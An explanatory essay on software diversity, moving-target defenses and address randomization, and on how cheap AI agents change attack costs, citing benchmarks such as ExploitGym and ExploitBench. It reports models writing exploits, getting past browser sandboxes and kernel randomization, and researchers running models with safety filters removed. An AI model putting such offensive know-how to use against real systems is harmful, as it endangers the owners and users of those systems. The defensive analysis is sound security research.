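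Every common fault in the first analysis turned up at both universities, so separating the students did not prevent shared mistakes. More than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They stressed that they had tested one small problem, and that voting could still be useful even if it worked less well than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating its methods and claims.

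Flaws that two systems share matter more for security than for reliability. A random input rarely triggers a shared flaw, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works on both systems. So it's useful to count the shared flaws, even those that rarely cause accidental failures.

Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *OS diversity for intrusion tolerance*, searched roughly 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and counted the flaws that appeared in more than one of 11 operating systems (55 possible pairs). Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common. An extension of the study to 18 years gave the same result.

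This result is more encouraging than the student experiment, perhaps because operating systems don't all implement one specification. But it covers only "several combinations", and others may share many flaws. A database also lists only reported flaws, so if someone reports a shared flaw for one system and nobody checks the other, the two look more different than they are. Published flaws have roughly doubled in 2026, largely because of AI, so the overlap is worth counting again.

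### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, because so many large organizations relied on the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many machines stayed down until somebody repaired them by hand.

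The outage did not involve an attack. Macs and Linux machines kept running, as did Windows machines with a different security product. *CyberInsecurity* had not dwelt on this kind of cascade, in which a single supplier reached all the affected computers directly and they did not infect each other. The outage also counts somewhat against the advice to let experts build one configuration and copy it everywhere, because that protects against local mistakes but spreads any mistake the experts make to every machine.

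### Two benefits of diversity

Companies with other security software escaped the outage because the faulty update wasn't on their machines. One benefit of diversity is that a flaw harms only the systems that contain it. This benefit doesn't depend on the cost of labor, or even on there being an attacker.

Diversity also forces an attacker to do new work for each new kind of target, which is what kept the wholesaler safe. People often confuse this benefit with the first because a monoculture has neither, but cheap labor affects them very differently.

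Suppose an attack on 10,000 companies costs $50,000 to develop for each purchasing program they use. If all the companies use the same program, the attacker pays $5 per company. If they are spread evenly over 100 programs, reaching all of them costs $5 million, or $500 per company, and most thieves won't bother. If agents cut the development cost to $500 per program, attacking all 100 programs costs $50,000, or $5 per company, the same as attacking companies that all used one program before agents.

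Any single flaw still exposes only 100 companies, so a bad update or an attack that relies on one lucky discovery does a hundredth of the damage.

That remaining benefit is smaller against an attacker who can obtain flaws in many programs at once. Geer's remark about decision-making also applies here. Worms needed identical machines because they couldn't adapt, but an agent-directed attack might. It would still need a flaw, a stolen password or misplaced trust for each new kind of system, so diversity would slow it, but probably less than it slowed Slammer.

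There is some direct evidence that adapting an attack to different systems now takes little labor. In their 2025 paper on the economics of exploits, Carlini and colleagues set up five test servers running different web software, written in four programming languages. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each server and asked it to make the same malicious change to the login system. An attacker without such a model would have had to write a separate version for each program. Using one set of instructions, the model made the change on all five servers at the first attempt, although one server didn't restart properly in the test setup.

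The experiment started after the break-in, so it doesn't show how much work getting in would have taken. The model had also presumably seen a great deal about popular programs such as WordPress in training, so programs that almost nobody uses would be a harder test.

### Flaws in little-used software

Carlini and colleagues picked 200 Chrome browser extensions at random from those with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 kilobytes of code, so that the model could read each one whole. They asked it to report any security flaws it found, then checked the reports themselves.

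| Result | Number | Computing cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions examined | 200 | $1.35 |
| Extensions the model flagged | 54 | $5.00 |
| Flaws the researchers confirmed | 19 | about $14 |
| High-severity flaws among them | 3 | $90 |

The whole run cost $270, not counting the researchers' time, which may well have been the larger expense. Nearly two-thirds of the model's reports were wrong, and it couldn't yet build and test a working attack.

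Carlini and colleagues judged that this was not yet profitable for criminals. Companies with millions of users were paying an average reward of $501 for a flaw of the same general type, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is worth far less. The judgment was reasonable in early 2025, but it depended on the model's price and its inability to test its own findings, both of which have changed quickly. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had managed two. This suggests that people no longer have to do all of the testing, although it was a different task on a much more popular program and so doesn't show what attacking the extensions would now cost.

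The researchers reported each confirmed flaw to the developer of the affected extension, and only one replied. This may be the most worrying part of the experiment. Software with few users has few attackers, but it also has few people looking for flaws and sometimes nobody to fix them. The users of such software depended on attackers' lack of interest more than they probably realized.

### Custom applications and legacy screens

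A program that a company commissioned for itself is the extreme case of little-used software. Only that company uses it, and most attackers can't study a copy on their own machines. An intruder has to work out both where its flaws are and how the business uses it.

In a test that bears on the second problem, Carlini and colleagues gave a model control of a logged-in session at a large international bank and told it to send $500 to a particular recipient. The model got through the bank's menus and forms with 11 clicks and 7 text entries, using about $3 of computing, so the site's layout would add only about that much to an attacker's costs. The real bank's second confirmation for new recipients gives much more protection, because it would have made the transfer fail.

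The wholesaler could add a confirmation like that to its own payments without replacing the old program.

In the bank test, the model read the code behind each page. An agent using an old program that offers only a screen has to look at the screen image and click, and it would presumably get details wrong, as agents did in the reimbursement portal of *OSWorld 2.0*.

Agents' trouble with unfamiliar software may protect unusual systems for a while. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie argue that language models work best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. They expect models to be weakest at finding and exploiting flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and custom-built financial systems.

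Schneier and Lie add the serious qualification that an attacker who already understands one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. If so, the labor needed for an attack would still protect unusual software, but the scarce labor would be that of specialists. A specialist freed from routine work could also attack many more targets than before. Schneier and Lie reasoned from how models learn and reported no tests of their own, and their argument concerns finding flaws in code more than operating an unusual interface with a stolen password.

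### Office networks and industrial systems

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks to measure whether a model can carry out a long attack. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, covers two of them. One imitates a corporate network. Capturing it completely requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment.

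Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so it would probably have captured the whole network more often with a higher one.

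The model never completed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. As the institute pointed out, the failure doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The result is also from April, and the strongest models of December 2026 are several releases newer, so it would be unwise to treat Cooling Tower as out of reach.

Both networks were easier to attack than a well-run real one. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. A defender who noticed the intrusion at step ten could have stopped an attempt that counted as a success in these tests. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

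The 3 complete captures still matter for the argument about differences, because the model worked out its own route through a network of many machines, where each step depended on what the last one turned up. That used to take days of skilled attention. Real industrial sites vary further because each plant has its own equipment and physical process. An attacker who wants to damage machinery has to understand the particular plant, though one who only wants a ransom may be content with the office computers.

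### When the same models write the software

Cheap AI labor also makes custom software available to more companies. A company that could never have paid programmers can now ask an AI model to write its purchasing program, so the number of different programs should grow. But these programs may share flaws if a handful of models write most of them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

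That excess is misleadingly low next to the tenfold excess of 1986, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Programs written in the same programming language failed together 17 to 155 times as often as expected.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from several companies. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

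Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems and solutions by twelve models in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of that potential improvement.

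Asking the models for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning barely changed how much their failures overlapped. Using different models reduced the overlap more. The overlap was greatest on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a program should accept. Attackers often look for mistakes there, so the average figures may understate the security problem.

Both studies counted wrong answers on small, self-contained problems, not security flaws as such. Many of the models Nogueira and colleagues used were small or already old, and newer models surely make fewer mistakes. In their study, the stronger models' failures were also less like those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

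Suppose the wholesaler replaces its 1990s program with one that an AI model wrote in an afternoon. The new program's screens and account codes may be unlike anyone else's, but an agent will get through them with little effort. Its flaws may be the same as those in thousands of other programs the same model wrote for other businesses. If so, the wholesaler would have lost the benefit of diversity that remained even when attacks took little effort, and it could not easily tell, because the programs would look different.

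## Randomized and moving targets

Defenders can deliberately create differences between systems. A computer can randomize some internal detail of a program, so that every copy does the same job but an attack built for one copy fails on the next. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, credit this idea to Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley, who published *Building Diverse Computer Systems* in 1997.

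The shuffling must change only details that honest users never rely on. A programming language usually doesn't specify where in memory a program keeps each item, so a correct program works the same wherever the items are. Many attacks that corrupt memory, however, depend on those locations. Shuffling memory doesn't prevent attacks that exploit a mistake in a program's logic, such as a purchasing system that lets employees approve their own payments, because every copy contains the same mistake.

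In their 2014 survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Larsen, Homescu and colleagues give two reasons why automatic diversity should work. The first, which resembles the reasoning behind cryptography, is that a lucky guess is unlikely if there are a very large number of possible variants. The second is that an attacker would have to repeat the work of adapting an attack for every variant, which they considered impractical in most cases. Cheap labor undermines only the second reason, so it matters which one a given defense relies on.

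### Address randomization

The most widely used form of automatic diversity is address space layout randomization (address randomization). A computer's memory is a row of numbered locations called addresses. Programs used to put their code and data at the same addresses on every machine, so an attacker could study one copy and learn the addresses for all of them. With address randomization, the operating system shifts large blocks of the program by a random distance each time it starts. The PaX project built the first version for Linux in about 2000. The main Linux kernel adopted a form of it in 2005, and Windows and Mac OS X followed in 2007.

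Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, set three requirements for a defense of this kind:

- Coverage: everything the attacker could use has to move.
- Unpredictability: there have to be too many possible positions to guess.
- Timeliness: the move has to come between the attacker's look at the system and the attack.

If randomization leaves one useful block of code in place, attackers will concentrate on that block, and moving the rest achieves nothing. Attackers did this with some widely used Windows libraries whose makers had not switched randomization on. Gaps remain in 2026. Carlini and colleagues note that FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, doesn't randomize where its kernel loads. Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and used it to take full control of a server over the network, although the flawed code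 also lacked another common protection.

Unpredictability can be measured in bits of entropy. On 64-bit Linux in 2014, the position of the shared libraries had 28 bits, or about 268 million possibilities. The position of the heap, where programs store data while running, had only 13 bits, or 8,192 possibilities.

### What else can move

Address randomization usually changes a program's memory addresses only when the program restarts. Moving-target defense changes a system's addresses, layout or configuration over time, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues, 2014) sorts these techniques into five domains.

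| Domain | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime environment | Memory layout or the encoding of instructions | Address randomization |
| Software | The program's own code | A compiler that produces a different version for each customer |
| Platform | The operating system or hardware underneath | A pool of unlike web servers that take requests at random |
| Network | Addresses, ports or routes | Computers that get a new network address every few minutes |
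| Data | The format in which a program stores or sends data | Web pages whose internal structure keeps changing |

An earlier survey by the same group found more than 120 papers on such techniques. Researchers had never tried the vast majority outside the laboratory.

Moving a target can also backfire. Okhravi and colleagues describe a vulnerable application that migrates between different platforms. Migration helps the defender if the attacker has to keep the application down continuously, because the attacker then needs a way into every platform. But if a moment's control of any one platform is enough, migration makes the attack easier, since the attacker can wait for the application to reach the weakest one.

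Network movement has a more basic difficulty, because customers have to be able to find a public web server and hiding it defeats its purpose. Okhravi and colleagues add that an organization that wants a closed network can get stronger protection from a virtual private network, which encrypts traffic between approved machines. Farris and Cybenko (2015) used expert judgments to rank 23 moving-target techniques, and those aimed mainly at networks were among the worst. Five of the top seven randomized memory addresses or instruction encodings.

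In *LLM* (the name of a defense, not a language model), Li (2026) tried to protect small office networks, which have few spare addresses to move to. The defense watches for scans of unused addresses, predicts which addresses the intruder will try next, and moves computers off them. Otherwise it moves computers only at a fixed interval, which saves effort when nobody is scanning. In a simulated network of 8 computers and 256 addresses, it was more secure and had less overhead than a simpler moving scheme. But Li trained and tested it on simulated scans that followed a few set patterns, and an agent that changed its approach after each miss might be harder to predict. An intruder also has only 256 addresses to check, which is at most 8 bits of entropy.

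### Why constant movement adds only one bit

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that a target that moves after every guess is only twice as hard to hit by pure guessing as one that stays still.

Suppose the secret has n bits, so that there are 2ⁿ possible layouts and exactly one is right. If the layout stays fixed, the guesser can cross off each wrong answer. The right answer is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere between, so the average number of tries is

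(1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ + 1) / 2 ≈ 2ⁿ⁻¹

If the layout changes after every try, crossing off answers is useless. Each try has a fresh chance of 1/2ⁿ, and the average number of tries until a success is the inverse of that chance:

1 / (1/2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ

Shacham and colleagues studied a version of address randomization that gave the relevant memory block 16 bits of randomness. An attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the layout stays fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every guess. Changing the layout that often is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness, and no other schedule adds more.

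The only other difference is in the worst case. A guesser is certain to find a fixed layout within 65,536 tries, but has about a 63% chance of finding a moving one in that many tries and may need many more.

Shacham and colleagues also tested guessing against a real web server with a flaw they had added. In ten trials, guessing took between 29 and 810 seconds, averaging 216. The documentation for PaX suggested adding a monitor that reacts to the crashes wrong guesses cause, but Shacham and colleagues doubted it would help. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a monitor that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take the site offline.

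The researchers expected more from larger secrets. A 64-bit computer would probably have at least 40 bits available for the secret. Guessing 40 bits would take about 550 billion tries on average, or roughly 115 years at the speed of their experiment. Going from 16 bits to 40 multiplies the work by almost 17 million, compared with a factor of two for constant movement.

Programs already did the guessing in 2004, so cheap labor hardly changes these figures.

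### What a leak does to the secret

An attacker can sometimes read a secret instead of guessing it, because some flaws cause a program to reveal part of its memory. Such a leak can reduce 28 bits of entropy to zero.

A small leak can reveal a lot, because most systems move memory in large blocks. Hobson and colleagues point out that Linux shifted all of a program's libraries together, so learning the position of one revealed the positions of the rest. Moving memory in smaller blocks makes each leak less informative, but it is harder to implement and can slow programs down.

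Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that attackers were increasingly relying on leaks, partly in response to randomization. In a 2026 survey of memory defenses in *SoK*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert write that researchers needed over a decade to show that randomizing code could not by itself stop attacks that reuse a program's existing code. The calculations about guessing were correct, but they applied only to attackers who had no other source of information.

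Changing the layout helps more against leaks than against guessing. If the layout changes after a leak and before the attacker can use it, the leaked information is useless. Shacham and colleagues noted this exception to their own result.

### When movement helps

Evans and colleagues worked through five kinds of attack and asked what re-randomizing a running system adds to randomizing it once.

| What the attacker does | What repeated movement adds |
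|---|---|
| Uses something the defense doesn't change | Nothing |
| Gets the program itself to apply the secret | Nothing |
| Guesses, or finds an attack that works for many possible secrets | At most doubles the expected time |
| Obtains the secret with a query and then attacks | Possibly enough, if the system moves extremely often |
| Learns the secret one piece at a time | Possibly a great deal |

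A four-byte secret has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can confirm each byte separately needs at most 1,024 guesses (4 × 256). If the secret changes partway through, the attacker has to start again.

How much this helps depends heavily on how often the secret changes. With a fixed secret, the attacker has an even chance of finishing within about 514 guesses. In Evans and colleagues' model, changing the secret after every 100 guesses raises that to about 76,000 guesses. Changing it after every 25 raises it to about 6 million, and after every 4, to about 12 billion. Slow changes bring only a small part of the benefit, and most of the rest requires changing the secret faster than many systems can. However, Evans and colleagues found that a system could change the secret encoding of its instructions every tenth of a second and run only 14% slower on average.

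Another design needs no secret. A server runs two copies of a program and sends every request to both. The copies use entirely different memory addresses, so no address that works in one can work in the other, and a mismatch in their behavior signals an attack. Guesses and leaks don't help the attacker because there is no secret to discover. However, the server has to run everything twice, and it is difficult to keep two copies of a complicated program exactly synchronized. An attack that doesn't depend on addresses would still work on both copies.

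### Movement at human speed

Many moving-target schemes rely on the attacker being slow. Suppose a target moves every 24 hours, a move ruins any attack in progress, and an attack begins at a random moment. An attack that takes a hours finishes in time with probability

1 − a/24

for a up to 24. An attacker who needs 20 hours must happen to start in the first 4 hours after a move, and the chance of that is 4/24, or about 17%. An attacker who needs one hour succeeds in 23 cases out of 24, or about 96%. The defense works exactly as before, but it now stops 1 attack in 24 instead of 5 in 6. To get back to 17%, the defender would have to move the target every 72 minutes, which is 20 times as often.

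The 17% figure understates the attacker's chances because it assumes a single attempt by an attacker who can't tell when the target moves. Five independent attempts would give about a 60% chance of at least one success. An attacker who notices each move can start right after one and always finish a 20-hour attack in time, so daily movement reliably stops only attacks that take longer than a day.

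Attacks do seem to be speeding up by about this much. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. But an attacker can do much of that work in advance on a private copy, where moving the real target doesn't interrupt it. Only the work from looking at the real target to finishing the attack has to fit between two moves.

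For some attacks, that interval was tiny long before AI agents. Evans and colleagues noted that a program can build an exploit automatically from leaked information, so the interval is about two network round trips. Daily or hourly movement never helped against such attacks. It worked against intruders who had to study a system by hand, and agents speed up that study.

Moving faster isn't always better, though, because each move uses resources and may disrupt honest users. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell at Sandia National Laboratories in the US modeled the effect of different settings in two ways. In both models, some settings left the protected system less secure.

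### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how these defenses hold up against AI. University researchers working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published the benchmark in May. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent received a known flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn them into a working exploit. To succeed, it had to use that flaw to run code it had no permission to run.

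The researchers first ran all 898 tasks with the standard defenses off. They then turned the defenses on and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Solved, defenses off | Still solved, defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

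The defenses stopped most of the exploits. Claude Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%, while the other five models together fell from 92 successes to 3. Claude Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its browser exploits (17 of 38) than of its kernel exploits (3 of 12), while GPT-5.5 kept a larger share in the kernel (8 of 22) than in the browser (3 of 27).

The second run left out the 741 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had failed with the defenses off, so 45 is a minimum for what it could do with them on. Most of those tasks would presumably have stayed unsolved, but each model had only one attempt at each task, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed. Some of the 157 successes were probably lucky too, and a repeat with the defenses still off would have lost a few, so part of the fall from 157 to 45 may have nothing to do with the defenses.

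The tests in every category enabled address randomization together with another protection, such as a sandbox that confines the damage inside the browser engine. The results therefore show what a normal package of defenses achieves, but not how much randomization contributes.

In other ways the benchmark understates what an attacker could do. With the defenses off, Claude Mythos Preview ran unauthorized code in 226 tasks, but 69 of those didn't count because it used a different flaw from the one supplied. A criminal would have little reason to care which flaw worked. The model also kept solving new tasks when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours.

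Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back much. GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, or roughly $260 per success with the defenses off. Successful runs averaged 50 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 55 for Claude Mythos Preview. Safety filters were a bigger obstacle. The researchers had special permission to run the models without them, and when they restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit.

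GPT-5.5 produced about twice as many exploits as GPT-5.4 with the defenses off (120 versus 54), but seven times as many with them on (21 versus 3). The counts with defenses on are small, and GPT-5.5's come from a larger pool of solved tasks. Even so, the increase suggests that models released since May may get past defenses that stopped nearly everything an older model tried.

### Is kernel randomization a hard barrier?

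Carlini and colleagues classed randomization of the kernel's memory layout as a hard barrier, but in the same report they described how their model, Claude Mythos Preview, got past it. In nearly a dozen cases, the model started from an ordinary account on a Linux machine and took full control by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. One flaw might reveal where things were in memory, and another would let the model use that information.

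The apparent contradiction can be resolved by distinguishing friction from randomization. More of the same work overcomes friction, so an agent that copies records one page at a time will eventually reach the last page. But if a random layout has enough bits, an attacker with one suitable flaw and no way to learn the layout can't make progress just by trying harder. The attacker needs a separate flaw that reveals the layout, and if the kernel has no such flaw, unlimited labor won't produce one. Carlini and colleagues probably had this distinction in mind.

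Randomization protects the kernel only if the attacker can't find a flaw that reveals the layout. The Linux kernel is enormous, and the model evidently did find such flaws. Searching for them takes labor of a kind that agents have made cheap. Suppose each flaw in a chain costs $50,000 to find and exploit (an invented figure). Randomization then adds $50,000 to the cost of an attack by requiring one more flaw. If the cost per flaw falls to $500, randomization adds only $500, even though its secret is as hard to guess as ever.

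Jacobs and colleagues distinguish defenses that isolate sensitive memory behind a boundary the system enforces from defenses that hide it and rely on the attacker not knowing where it is. Address randomization is the second kind. Carlini and colleagues named it as a hard barrier alongside the rule that no memory may be both writable and executable, but that rule is enforced and has no secret to leak. Attackers have long had ways to do without such memory, but knowing more about the system doesn't weaken the rule itself. It seems odd to put the rule and address randomization in the same category without a qualification.

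Kernel randomization is more than friction, though, because its strength depends on how many leaks remain. Defenders can reduce that number, perhaps with the same models that attackers use, and each repair lasts unless someone introduces a new leak. Defenses that rely on tedium can't be repaired this way once a machine can do the tedious work. The attacker's distance from the kernel also matters. The model's attempts to attack the Linux kernel from outside all failed, perhaps partly because an outsider has fewer ways to make the kernel leak information.

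So kernel randomization is a hard barrier for as long as its secret stays secret, and how long that is depends partly on labor.

### Secrets and second looks

Moving defenses differ in how an attacker can find out what has changed. Users don't need to know where a program sits in memory, so the system can keep the location secret and choose it from a huge range. The same is true of a secret encoding of instructions. Cheap labor weakens both defenses mainly by making leaks easier to find. Compiling a program differently for each customer also depends on secrecy, but that secrecy lasts only while nobody else can read the customer's copy. Shacham and colleagues warned that any user of a shared machine could discover the layout of libraries randomized at compile time.

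Other moving defenses change something the system must show its visitors. A web server that rebuilds its pages every hour, as some sites do to deter automated copying, still has to send each visitor a page that a browser can display. A computer that changes its network address must stay reachable by the other computers that use it. Rotating between platforms hides little from an attacker who can tell from the responses which platform is answering. In each case the attacker only has to look again, so the defense relies on the time and attention that looking used to take.

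Some schemes combine movement with a real barrier, which can make the movement seem more effective than it is. In Li's network, computers get each other's current addresses from a central directory, which provides them only after checking that the request is legitimate. An intruder who can't pass the check has to search for the address, but one who already controls an approved computer may be able to get it from the directory.

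The wholesaler could create its own moving defense by rearranging the purchasing screens every night. A thief who had spent days learning the old layout would have to start over, and in 2015 that might well have been enough protection. An agent takes a new screenshot after every action anyway, so a new layout would add perhaps a few steps to its task. The clerks, who know the old screens by heart, would have to learn a new layout every morning.

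## Tedious exploitation, closed code and the delay before patching

A thief who has no password for the wholesaler's purchasing system might look for a flaw in the underlying software. Until recently, that usually took an expert. Operating systems and browsers contain protections that slow down anyone trying to turn a flaw into a working attack, and many companies keep their source code private. System owners also hope to install each fix before anyone works out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. These defenses all rely at least partly on expert time being scarce.

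Nearly all the evidence on whether AI changes this comes from agents that work in code rather than through a graphical interface, but attackers have little reason to use a graphical interface for this kind of work.

### ExploitBench

Many flaws at first let an attacker only crash a program. Taking control requires several more steps, and software makers add protections, called mitigations, that make each step harder. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far AI models get through these steps, using 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal protections on. For each flaw, the models received the vulnerable code and the fix, and had three runs of up to 300 turns. Automatic checks, with no AI model as judge, determined how far each run got.

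The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each stage in at least one run. The sandbox is meant to stop a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the browser.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
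| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

None of the other three models in the test got past the sandbox.

In a second version of the test, automatic messages urged models not to stop early or waste their last turns. Claude Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws in that version. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, combined the two versions and counted 21 different flaws. GPT-5.5 also succeeded once, when it worked through OpenAI's own programming tool. (Cheng and colleagues, writing a week later, credit the only other successful model with two flaws.)

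Each run cost $204, so three runs at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw that Claude Mythos Preview exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use. If that reward roughly reflects the price of expert work, the model did the work for about a seventh as much.

In one case, the model wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit, both experts, had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Friction is supposed to deter attackers this way, but the model carried out the plan.

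These successes have limits. Running code in V8 is roughly like taking over one browser tab, and other protections still separate that tab from the rest of the computer. The flaws came from a tracker of V8 exploits, so they may be easier to exploit than most. As in ExploitGym, the models didn't have to find the flaws themselves.

Claude Mythos Preview got past V8's sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained limited control inside it, although results from the eight publicly available models alone would suggest that the sandbox is a hard barrier. A record of failed attacks therefore isn't enough to show that a defense passes the free-labor test. There also has to be a reason why more effort wouldn't help.

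### Attacks the model could not complete

The Linux kernel held up better against attacks from outside. Carlini and colleagues reported that several thousand scans with Claude Mythos Preview found flaws but produced no working remote attack. The model also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers who share a computer.

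Most crashes didn't lead to control of the program. The researchers ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where open-source programs accept outside input. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and gained full control in ten cases.

Several thousand scans take a lot of labor, so tedium alone probably doesn't explain the kernel's resistance to remote attack. The model's successful remote attack on FreeBSD, where some of the usual protections were missing, also suggests that the protections made a difference. But the scans were searches for flaws, and the researchers didn't report how long the model spent trying to exploit each flaw it found. The result can also change a lot in a single model generation, since the predecessor of the April 2026 model they tested had almost never written a working exploit on its own.

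### The macOS exploit

In May 2026, a small security firm called Calif announced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) switched on. Apple had spent five years developing MIE, which it built into its newest chips to stop attacks that corrupt memory. According to Apple's research, MIE disrupted every publicly known exploit chain against current iPhone software. Calif believes its exploit was the first public one of its kind.

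Calif writes that Bruce Dang found the flaws on April 25, Dion Blazakis joined two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. They had a working exploit on May 1, six days after Dang found the flaws. Calif also credits Claude Mythos Preview with discovering the flaws quickly, because they belonged to familiar types, and with helping throughout. The team relied on human expertise to get past MIE, because the protection was new and Calif thought bypassing it might be tricky for a model on its own.

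Three experts with a strong model defeated Apple's protection in less than a week. The model didn't do this alone, but Calif didn't report a test in which it tried to and failed. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without the model, so any estimate of how much it sped up the work is a guess.

Calif describes protections like MIE as a way to make exploitation harder when a company can't prevent it completely. By that description, MIE fails the free-labor test, because an attacker with unlimited expert help would eventually find any flaws that still work against it. MIE is still valuable because it makes many other flaws useless to an attacker.

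Only knowledge of a new protection remained scarce, and that advantage may not last. Apple has since fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. Calif planned to publish a full account after a conference in August, and future models will be able to learn from it.

### Closed and obfuscated code

Programmers write source code, which has readable names and often comments that explain it. A compiler translates this into instructions for the processor and throws away most of what helps a human reader. Companies that sell closed software usually ship only the translated program, often after removing any remaining labels. To find a flaw, an outsider has to reverse engineer the program, which means working out what its instructions do and what the numbers in memory stand for. Some companies make this harder with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without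 changing what it does.

Neither practice can keep a program secret from someone with a copy and enough time, because the processor needs the instructions to run them. Closed code that customers install on their own machines therefore fails the free-labor test. A program that runs only on its owner's servers is safer because outsiders can't get a copy. A leaked copy would have no more protection than any other closed program.

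Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview was extremely good at reconstructing plausible source code from closed-source programs stripped of their labels. The team used this ability to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some of the flaws could crash servers remotely, and others gave full control of a smartphone or desktop computer.

The report gives no success rate or cost for this work. It also doesn't name the products, because their makers hadn't yet fixed the flaws. So it is hard to say how much cheaper reverse engineering has become, or how often the reconstructed code was wrong.

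### Rebuilding video games

Video-game hobbyists provide a more public example. For years they have rebuilt the source code of existing games, which lets players run them more smoothly or on wider screens. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes a site opened in 2024 that tracked these projects' progress. The site focused on matching decompilation, in which the rebuilt code must compile into exactly the same program as the original.

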